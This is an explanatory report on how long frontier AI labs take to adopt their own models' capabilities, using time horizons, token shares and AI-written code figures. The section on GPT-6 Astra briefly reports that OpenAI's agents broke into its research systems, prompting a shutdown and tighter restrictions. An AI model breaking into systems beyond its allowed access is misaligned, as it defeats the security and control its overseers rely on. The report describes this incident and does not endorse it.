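# The delay between an AI capability and its use inside frontier AI laboratories

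## How frontier laboratories use their own models

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies sell access to their models and also use them in their own research, where the models now write code, monitor experiments and help interpret results. The adoption delay is the time between a model first being able to do a kind of work and staff using it for that work at a stated level. This delay can last weeks or months.

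Staff often get a new model before the public does. The point at which they may start using it is called internal access. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 essay on its use of its own Claude models, lists Claude Mythos Preview twice in its charts, once at internal access and once at release. In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Outsiders who can test only public models therefore see a somewhat earlier stage of the technology than staff do.

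### The six phases of AI R&D

AI R&D is the research and engineering by which companies design, train and test new models. AI is much better at some parts of this work than at others, so it helps to have a list of tasks. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI drew up a list of more than sixty, grouped into six phases. It is modeled on O*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that O*NET's first task for a computer research scientist is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost anything an AI engineer does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use AI, sorts their usage by Epoch AI's six phases.

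Suppose a team suspects that cleaner training data would make a model better at mathematics. The project would go through the phases roughly like this:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. The team's lead picks this experiment over four others that need the same chips.
- Design the research idea and the engineering specification. Someone plans two small models, one for the old data and one for the cleaned data, so that the comparison is fair.
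- Build the code and the datasets. Someone writes the program that filters the data.
- Run the training and the tests, and keep the hardware going. Someone watches the training run and restores it when it crashes.
- Analyze what came out. The team checks whether the better score comes from the cleaner data or from test questions that slipped into it.
- Communicate the findings. Someone writes a memo for the people who will decide whether the next large model should use the method.

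Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, on a scale of automation levels from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, people do not use AI for the task, and at AL1 it is an occasional convenience. At AL2, AI speeds up parts of the work while a human leads. At AL3, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises, corrects and approves the work. At AL5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the raters' own judgments, which Epoch AI calls "quite subjective". Epoch AI also concedes that a list of human tasks would miss any progress that future AI systems might make by methods that look nothing like human research.

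OpenAI's researchers use agents very unevenly across the phases of their work. In January 2026, most of what the agents produced was research and infrastructure code. OpenAI found that by August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. Ideas have also come mostly from people. Researchers in pretraining (the first and broadest stage of a model's training) credited humans with every central idea they could identify behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Their colleagues in later training and in safety monitoring still named only human ideas.

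Agents' success rates can differ widely even between similar tasks in the same phase. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a second OpenAI report, from November 2026, puts the rate at which agents succeed on their own at 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them, both of which belong to the run phase. Across whole phases, the rate was 69% for communication and 58% for analysis between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. It therefore makes little sense to assign a model a single adoption delay. A laboratory will have different delays for monitoring runs and launching them, and perhaps cannot yet foresee when it will use models to decide which runs are worth the money.

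### From chatbots to coding agents

Anthropic says that until about 2023, its employees worked much as people did at any other technology company, typing code and documents on laptops. After chatbots arrived, an engineer could ask one for a short piece of code, but had to copy the answer into a text editor, run it and take any error message back to the chatbot. Each round of correction took the engineer's time because the chatbot could not run the code itself.

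A coding agent closes that loop. It is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic brought out its own, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. The early agents wrote and edited files; by mid-2026 agents could run the code themselves and pass hours of work on to other agents. Anthropic dates a change in its engineers' output to this step: the lines of code that each of them merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. (By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, on a definition that needs some care.)

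In one incident at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, which Anthropic estimates would normally have been two to three days' work. The example is Anthropic's own and presumably one of its better ones. Pasting text into a chatbot would not have been enough, because most of the job consisted of trying things on live machines.

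Once an agent can work alone for an hour, its user can start another while it runs. Infobae reports that the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026, but that two thirds of the company's researchers later ran four or more at once during their periods of peak use.

### Time horizons

Dating a capability requires a way to measure it. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which the non-profit evaluator METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

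METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most of them takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then sets an AI agent to work on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%, or 80%. In a simple form the curve is

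p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an imagined model with h = 8 hours and b = 1. It has an even chance at a task that takes a person eight hours. At two hours the formula gives 1 / (1 + 2/8), which is 0.8, so its 80% horizon is two hours. The same model, honestly described, is thus an "eight-hour" model or a "two-hour" model, depending on how much failure the speaker has in mind.

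An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human eight hours. An agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most work inside a laboratory is messier. The human in the comparison is therefore someone with little background, such as a new hire or a freelancer.

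Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. From May 2026 it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations of public models, from 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. It takes these figures from another news outlet, so they deserve some caution. To test models on work that calls for judgment, METR also asked them to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

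### Ability, use and effect

METR's tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A usage measure is how much a laboratory uses AI in its own work, such as the share of code that AI writes or the hours that agents run. An effect measure is an estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Public discussion often confuses the three, and the imagined model with the eight-hour horizon helps to distinguish them.

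Suppose a model finishes training in January, and the laboratory's tests find that it can launch a training run correctly nine times out of ten. That is a capability evaluation, and its result doesn't depend on whether the laboratory then uses the model. Staff get access in February. Agents launch 5% of the laboratory's training runs that month, 30% in May and 55% in June, as people learn what they can safely leave to the model. Those percentages are a usage measure, and they rise elevenfold even though the model doesn't change.

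Agents can take over a whole task without speeding up research much. If launching runs used to take a tenth of researchers' working time and never held a project up, handing all of it to agents lets the same people do at most about 11% more work (1 divided by 0.9). An effect measure estimates the actual gain, for instance by comparing how quickly the laboratory's models improve before and after the change. This takes months of data, and someone has to separate the contribution of AI from that of extra chips and staff.

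In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly treat capability evaluations as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research, and propose separate metrics for how far it does so in practice and for the consequences. They separate these because good benchmark results may not translate into productivity, given the friction of real workplaces. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more bluntly from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can manage.

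Figures for how much laboratories use their own models differ greatly from figures for the effect on their progress. In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays (eight hours of agents running) per calendar day, eleven times the May figure. OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to lag behind such numbers. METR spent from 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave those answers very little weight,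 partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Some figures don't fit neatly into one category. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. These rates depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate as well as on the agents' capability, and OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from a change in those choices. If staff delegate harder work, the success rate can fall even as the model improves.

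### Usage-based triggers

A usage-based trigger is a rule that requires someone to report, review or act when a measure of usage passes a set level. A government might, for example, require a laboratory to notify a named office within two weeks once agents launch half of its training runs. The case for such a rule is that, if AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities may arrive before institutions can prepare for them. Chan and colleagues argue that policymakers need data on automation to decide what companies must report and how much human involvement to insist on. OpenAI wants laboratories to be obliged to track and publish such indicators. Anthropic notes that a credible pause in AI development would have to specify what triggers it. Usage is an appealing basis for a rule because a laboratory can count it from its own logs, whereas METR's estimate of its effect took eleven weeks of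 privileged access and rests on evidence that Anthropic largely removed from the public version.

However, thresholds tend to lag behind events. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. When METR's findings came out in November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read them as a sign that the company had probably already passed it, according to a comment in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That threshold concerns effects, which are slow to measure. A usage threshold should be quicker to measure, but it lags too. In the imagined laboratory, the model could launch training runs in January, but agents did not launch half of them until June. If time horizons double every four months, the laboratory's best model by then might handle tasks more than twice as long as the model that triggered the threshold could.

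## Where the delay begins and ends

The imagined laboratory above had a model that could launch training runs in January, and its agents launched more than half of them by June, which makes a delay of about five months. The example was easy because it involved only two dates and left no doubt about what they meant. In real work, at least five stages have dates of their own:

1. Capability: a model can do the task when someone prompts it properly and gives it the tools it needs.
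2. Access: staff may use the model.
3. Routine use: staff turn to it for that task as a matter of course.
4. Reliance: staff accept its results without checking them closely.
5. Speed-up: research goes measurably faster.

The adoption delay runs from capability to routine use:

delay = U(u) − C(c)

The delay runs from C(c), the date a model first did the task at success rate c, to U(u), the date staff first used AI for a share u of such tasks. Staff usually get access to the model between these dates, which divides the delay into the time before they could use it and the time when they could but didn't. The capability date is generally the hardest to pin down. Nobody can record a capability before testing for it, so a late test makes the delay look shorter than it was.

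Reliance can come long after routine use. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work on average, up from 28% a year earlier (Anthropic, 2025). Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, though some may have taken this to mean no checking and others only light checking. If routine use means half of daily work, respondents had reached it on average by that summer, but most were still far from reliance.

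### The choice of levels

Suppose that a laboratory's best model reaches a 50% success rate on eight-hour tasks in January. On the simple success curve given earlier, with b = 1, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. To succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of 32 hours, which is two doublings away. If horizons double every four months, the laboratory gets there in September. Suppose also that its agents do 30% of its eight-hour tasks by May and half of them by November. The delay is then:

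| | Agents do 30% of the tasks (May) | Agents do half of the tasks (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds at 50% (January) | 4 months | 10 months |
| Model succeeds at 80% (September) | −4 months | 2 months |

All four figures describe the same laboratory in the same year. The negative figure means that staff gave agents a lot of work before the agents could do it reliably, presumably because staff lost little when an attempt failed.

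Measuring the delay with real data also requires choosing how to average over people. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex inside OpenAI and among its customers. They counted output tokens, the small units in which a model writes, and compared the share from Codex with the share from the chatbot ChatGPT. In June 2026, the average engineer at a customer firm produced 26.8% of their tokens with Codex. But Codex accounted for 88.3% of these engineers' combined tokens, because the minority who used it used it heavily. If the stated level is one half, these firms had passed it when measured by combined tokens, but were just over halfway to it when measured by the average engineer's share.

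### A new tool: Codex at OpenAI

People who adopt a new kind of tool have to learn what to hand over to it, how to describe the task and how to judge the result. When a better model appears in a tool they already use, they may only have to select it from a menu. One would therefore expect the two delays to differ, and the limited evidence suggests they do, though the evidence is stronger for new tools than for new models.

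OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025. At that point it worked only from a command line, where the user types instructions instead of clicking on buttons. For the first few months it made little difference to how the company worked: according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the average employee spent less than 10% of their tokens on Codex through August. Engineers then moved first, and the other departments followed several months later:

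| Average worker in | Codex share of tokens | Reached by about | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | over 50% | December 2025 | 8 |
| Engineering | over 90% | March 2026 | 11 |
| Legal and recruiting | 20% | early April 2026 | 12 |
| Legal and recruiting | 75% | early May 2026 | 13 |

Finance also passed 50% around April. In January, more than half of engineers' AI use was already in Codex, while the share in legal and recruiting was close to zero. These departments started much later than engineering but then switched much faster. Their switch may have been even quicker than it appears in the table, because each figure from Johnston and colleagues covers the preceding 28 days, which spreads a sudden change over several weeks.

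The lawyers and recruiters had several advantages over the engineers of 2025. Their colleagues had spent months finding out what Codex was good for, and OpenAI was running training sessions and collecting regular feedback to promote its use across the company. Codex had also become easier to use with the launch of a desktop app, which OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) dates to February. If the delay is measured from the app's launch instead of the command-line release, the legal department took about two months to pass the halfway mark rather than twelve.

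The token share is an imperfect measure of usage because it compares only two OpenAI products and leaves out work that people do without AI. A lawyer who writes nearly everything unaided and asks Codex one question a week would count as having switched entirely to Codex. The two products also overlap. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of requests to Codex led it to use at least one outside tool, as did 21.9% of requests to ChatGPT. Some of the apparent shift to agents was therefore people moving similar conversations from ChatGPT to Codex.

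### Claude Code's first months at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the delay began before Claude Code existed. Its creator, Boris Cherny, recalls in the Latent Space podcast interview *Claude Code* that he started by experimenting with the same public interface to Claude that any customer could use. One experiment, which reacted to the music he was playing, became useful only when he let the model run commands on his computer and write code. This gave the model the tools it needed without making it more capable. Anyone inside or outside Anthropic could have done this earlier.

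Staff then adopted the tool very quickly. Cherny's team gave it first to a core group, who all began using it every day, and then to all of the company's engineers and researchers. He remembers the chart of daily users as "vertical, like, for days". Staff could use the tool for free. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that engineers flocked to it for months while it was still internal, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing them to use it. Staff probably had the tool for four or five months before the public preview of February 2025, which would put its internal launch in September or October 2024.

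The same months look quite different when use is measured by the share of code Claude wrote. Anthropic says the percentage of its merged code written by Claude was "in the low single digits" before the public preview. Engineers can use and like a tool every day while still writing nearly all of the code themselves. If the stated level is daily use by most technical staff, the delay after access was perhaps a few weeks. If it is half of all merged code, Anthropic reached it at some point between February 2025 and May 2026, by which time the share was above 80%. The share also varied by team. Soon after the public launch, Cherny said Claude had written about 80% of Claude Code's own code, with a lot of human review.

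The figures of days for Anthropic and eight months for OpenAI aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on how many people used the agent at all on a given day and the second on a share of tokens. Daily users at OpenAI might have risen just as steeply in 2025. Claude Code's product manager, Cat Wu, later said in Every's *Transcript* that 70 or 80% of Anthropic's technical staff use it every day. That is lower than Cherny's "everyone", so he may remember use in those first weeks as a little higher than it was.

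### A new model in a familiar tool

By June 2026 the average engineer at OpenAI produced 99% of their tokens with Codex, so that share could hardly rise further, though the amount of use still could. The median engineer's monthly token output was 27 times what it had been in November, and the median researcher's was 56 times. Once a tool is this familiar, the effect of a new model is visible only in how heavily people use it.

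OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, valued at customer prices. The software developer Simon Willison describes the company's chart as showing that this figure stayed between about $150 and $165 from June into July and then climbed steeply. His best guess is that staff got access in late July to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, median spending rose nearly fourfold within about a month of access. By comparison, OpenAI's engineers had taken eight months to move half of their use to Codex.

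This is only a guess, however, and the timing seems to count against it, because spending rose most steeply in the same weeks that OpenAI was making Astra harder to use. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service in which it trained its models, after discovering that its agents had broken into its research systems. It restored the service with tighter restrictions, and on 7 August it added more for Astra specifically. The rise in spending and the restrictions are compatible, since most of what OpenAI reports about the restrictions' effect concerns training, and researchers may still have had Astra as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass and an initial period of restricted use, followed by broader access for staff, but it doesn't date these steps. Astra may therefore have had two internal access dates, one for a few people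 and one for most.

The dollar figures may also exaggerate the rise. Spending is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token, and a new model may well cost more. If it cost twice as much, an increase from $165 to $600 would mean only 1.8 times as many tokens. Researchers might also have been running more agents at once with the models they already had. Daily token counts for each model, which OpenAI must have, would probably settle the matter.

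According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos Preview became available internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Since staff began with an early version, their head start with the finished model was probably shorter than 42 days. If Willison's guess about Astra is correct, OpenAI's staff had that model for about six weeks before its release on 3 September.

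Anthropic's researchers seem to have taken up Mythos Preview quickly. The company polled 130 of them in March, at most five weeks after they got access. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. It is also unclear from the answers how much of their work people gave to Mythos Preview, or how much of the gain they would have had with its predecessor. But the answers suggest that many researchers had used the model enough by then to have an opinion. If it had been a completely new kind of tool, most of them would still have been learning to use it.

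### Waiting for a better Codex

The eight months that OpenAI's engineers took are hard to interpret because the tool kept changing. OpenAI says that use of Codex "grew in tandem" with what Codex could do. The time from launch to routine use therefore includes both the wait for a good enough version and the time people took to adopt it, and only the second is an adoption delay. If the first version good enough to be given most of an engineer's work came out in October 2025, six of the eight months were waiting and two were adoption. If the April version was already good enough, all eight were adoption.

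There is decent evidence that waiting for a better tool contributed to the delay, at least outside engineering. A command-line tool for programmers suited few lawyers. The non-technical departments took up Codex in the months after the desktop app came out. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports a similar pattern at customer firms, where the number of weekly Codex users has grown 108-fold since February in legal work and 41-fold in recruiting, against fivefold in engineering. These multiples start from tiny numbers of users. But OpenAI's internal training sessions can hardly explain growth at other firms, so improvements to the tool are the more likely common cause.

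Johnston and colleagues argue that capability alone can't explain how people use agents, because use differs even where the same model is available. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens that OpenAI's employees generated across Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for customer organizations and 16.5% for individual customers. The gap remains among people with the same job. Codex's share was above 85% for the average lawyer at OpenAI, compared with 1.9% for the average legal user at a customer firm. Johnston and colleagues attribute such gaps to access to the right files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills, and whether anyone has set up a process for reviewing the output.

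This argument is good for OpenAI's customers but weaker for OpenAI itself, where most of these obstacles were small to begin with. Staff there know the models well, can use them without limit and often work on the systems that Codex runs on. They may also have had newer models than the customers did. The comparison shows that a capable tool can go largely unused for months at an ordinary firm, but not how many of the eight months at OpenAI had the same cause.

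The boundary between waiting and adoption is also blurry in places. Codex users can write "skills", which are reusable instructions for a particular job, such as preparing a team's regular report. In one week of June 2026, 96.2% of Codex users at OpenAI used at least one skill, compared with 30.4% at customer organizations. Suppose Codex reviews contracts badly until someone in the legal department writes a skill for it, then reviews them well. By the definition above, the model had the capability all along, because it could do the task once properly equipped, so the time it took someone to write the skill is part of the adoption delay. The desktop app is harder to classify, because lawyers could not have built it themselves but OpenAI could have built it for them sooner.

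OpenAI could separate waiting from adoption with three kinds of data. The simplest would come from running every version of Codex since April 2025 on the same few hundred real tasks from each department, using the best instructions now available. This would show when Codex became able to do each kind of work at any chosen success rate.

Records of individual attempts would show why people held back. Lawyers who tried Codex in the autumn of 2025 and gave up after poor results were waiting for a better tool, but those who never opened it were not, even if it would have given them poor results too. The token shares can't distinguish the two groups because both would be close to zero.

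An experiment would provide the most convincing evidence. When a new version is ready, the company could give it to a random half of its teams a month early, and give training to a random half chosen independently. If use jumps with the new version, whether or not teams had training, people had mostly been waiting for a better version. If use jumps with training, even among teams still on the old version, they had mostly been learning how to use the tool. The experiment would be easy to arrange, but the company might not approve it because half of its researchers would have to spend a month without its best tool.

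## The share of laboratory code written by AI

Laboratories quote the share of their code that AI writes more readily than almost any other usage measure. The figures also go back further than OpenAI's token shares, to the time before coding agents, so they offer another way to date the point at which staff handed half of a kind of work to AI. The trouble is that each company counts code differently. These are the main figures so far:

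| Company | Date | AI's share | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | over 25% | new code |
| Google | April 2025 | about 30% | new code |
| Google | Fall 2025 | 50% | new code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | new code |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | low single digits | merged lines |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | merged lines |
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | about 80% | the company's code |

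All of Google's figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. McKenna (2024) reported the October 2024 figure, which Pichai gave on an earnings call. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, recalls the April 2025 figure. Pichai (2026) gave the other two in *Cloud Next ‘26*. Anthropic published its own in June 2026. OpenAI's comes from a conference talk by its president, Greg Brockman, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*.

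### What each company counts

Anthropic measures how many of its merged lines of code Claude wrote. Merged code has been added to the shared codebase, which colleagues build on and customers may end up using. Computer Weekly quotes Google's Pichai as saying in 2024 that AI generates the code and engineers then review and accept it, which leaves unclear whether Google counts characters, lines or whole changes. The fullest definition comes from Google's Paige Bailey, quoted in Roo Code's *Over Half of Google's Production Code Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). She counted code that engineers check in each week, that passes review and that nobody later rolls back. Roo Code has an interest in the subject because it sells coding tools, but it quotes Bailey's own words.

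Google's own engineers had published a much higher figure before Pichai's first one. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported in June 2024 that AI helped to complete 50% of code characters. Their measure was

share = accepted characters / (accepted characters + typed characters)

where the accepted characters are those that an engineer took over from AI suggestions. Pasted text doesn't count at all. Four months later Pichai gave about half as much. Google's engineers had presumably not gone off AI over the summer, so the definition must have changed. Suppose that an engineer types 100 characters, accepts 100 from the AI and pastes 200 from elsewhere. On the June formula the AI's share is 50%, but it is 25% of everything that ends up in the file. Whether pasted text is the actual reason for the gap is unclear. But the choice of formula moves the date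 on which Google reached one half from fall 2025 to June 2024 or earlier, and so changes any adoption delay based on that level by more than a year.

The two figures also cover different kinds of work. In 2024 the AI mostly provided autocomplete, which offered to finish a line that an engineer had begun. Autocomplete supplied only about 3% of Google's code in 2022, according to Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*. By April 2026, Pichai was describing engineers who assign whole jobs to groups of agents.

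OpenAI's 80% is harder to interpret. The Next Web points out that it could mean that AI writes 80% of the lines that go into OpenAI's codebase, or that AI is involved in some way in 80% of the coding. Brockman added that it is hard to know what percentage AI does not write, which suggests that the figure is more a guess than a count. At the company's 2025 developer conference, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "Codex users" wrote almost all new code at OpenAI, according to techyes' *Sam altman almost all new code written at openai today is written*. That would be true even if every engineer asked Codex one question a week and typed the rest of the code by hand, so it doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote. Codex's 99.8% share of OpenAI's tokens isn't a share of code either, since an agent also uses tokens to read files, plan and write memos.

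The only figures for Meta are targets. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports from internal documents that Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it expected 65% of the engineers on some teams to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. This second target is considerably lower than Google's level, although Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes the two as similar. If all engineers write equal amounts of code and the other 35% don't use AI, a team can meet the target with AI writing about half of its code (0.65 × 0.75 is 0.49).

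All of these counts need a record of who wrote what. An autocomplete tool can log each suggestion that an engineer accepts, but agents' work is harder to track. Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex*, part of an index of coding agents, counts the public code that Codex has produced on GitHub, but only where the agent works through its own account or declares its authorship. Amplifying treats its totals as a minimum. Estimates that depend on declared authorship can vary by 30 to 40% from one measurement to the next. A company can keep better records of its own staff's work, but Anthropic says that its system for attributing code also has gaps.

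### One week's code, three shares

In a hypothetical week, a laboratory's staff and agents produce the following lines of code. The auto-generated files come from ordinary software that turns a template into code without AI or manual typing.

| | By AI | By people | By other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production changes (merged) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Auto-generated files (merged) | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
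| Throwaway scripts (not merged) | 19,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The laboratory could report any of three shares:

- AI wrote 64% of all merged lines (8,000 of 12,500).
- It wrote 80% of the merged lines that either a person or an AI wrote (8,000 of 10,000).
- It wrote 90% of everything that people and AI wrote that week, including scripts that someone ran once and deleted (27,000 of 30,000).

If the records also missed a tenth of the AI's production code, the lowest share would fall to 58%. Counting changes instead of lines could raise the share, because a 500-line change counts as "AI-assisted" even if an engineer only asked an agent to tidy up one function and the agent wrote 10 lines.

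This is roughly the situation at Anthropic. Its leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, while the company's measured figure is just over 80%. A footnote in its essay explains that the leaders include scripts and experimental code, whereas the measured figure covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic gives two other reasons for considering the lower figure conservative. The attribution system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include auto-generated code that no human typed either. The 80% is therefore closest to the 64% in the example.

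People who repeat the figures tend to drop these distinctions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* report on the same essay. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus" on a podcast that spring. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by*, lists his figure alongside those of ten other companies and warns that some of them refer to new code, some to shipped code and some to work that AI only assisted.

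### Eight times as much code per engineer

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic attributes the figure to "the typical engineer". However, Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, points out that it is an average, total lines divided by the number of contributors, so a few people with dozens of agents may account for much of it. Anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months counts as a contributor, so a salesperson who merges one small script would bring the average down.

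Most of the rise was recent. Output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa argues that lines written in 2026 may be worth less than those written in 2024, partly because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten open-source developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks done with AI as on tasks done without it. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls "sketchy", is 1.83. Applying it to Anthropic would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold.

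People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write. Staff at METR, for example, have generated a tool that maps the dependencies between a project's tasks, and have redone an entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks this matters more than Kwa allows. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's engineers are producing only about two and a half times as much useful code as before.

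Kwa's reply to the objection about wordiness is fairly convincing. Code output more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code, and the newer models were by most accounts not much wordier than their predecessors. The objection about low-value code is harder for outsiders to answer, because only Anthropic can see what the extra lines do.

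Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, which is presumably why nobody had done it. But the time that work done with AI would have taken by hand is only an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently, as Epoch AI notes in an analysis of Codex's public codebase. More code also means more to review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds that, at 718 firms, review kept coding agents from raising software output as much as they raised coding productivity.

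### Amodei's forecast

In March 2025, a month after the public preview of Claude Code, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He added that it might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. This forecast can serve as a test of the adoption delay. A few weeks earlier, AI had been writing only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's own code.

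In September, when the six months had passed, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but not uniformly.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examined the claim a little over seven months after the forecast. Redwood read the forecast charitably, as one about Anthropic alone. It counted code that staff commit to the company's codebases, including code that nobody would have written without AI, but excluded one-off scripts and the data that models generate for training. It concluded that the forecast had failed, because only a minority of teams were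 at around 90% and the company average was more like 50%. With one-off scripts included, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

Redwood had no access to Anthropic's records. It based its 50% estimate on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations, some of them with Anthropic employees. The estimate is an informed guess, but it is the best evidence on when Anthropic passed the halfway mark. Anthropic's own figures show only that this happened between February 2025 and May 2026, and Redwood's estimate narrows it to around October 2025. Google reported 50% for the same season, and by December the average engineer at OpenAI was doing more than half of their AI work in Codex. The three measures are too different for the exact order to mean much, but all three companies seem to have passed the halfway mark within a few months of one another.

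Redwood expected the forecast to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. Anthropic's figure of over 80% dates from the fourteenth month and, taken literally, still falls short of the forecast 90%.

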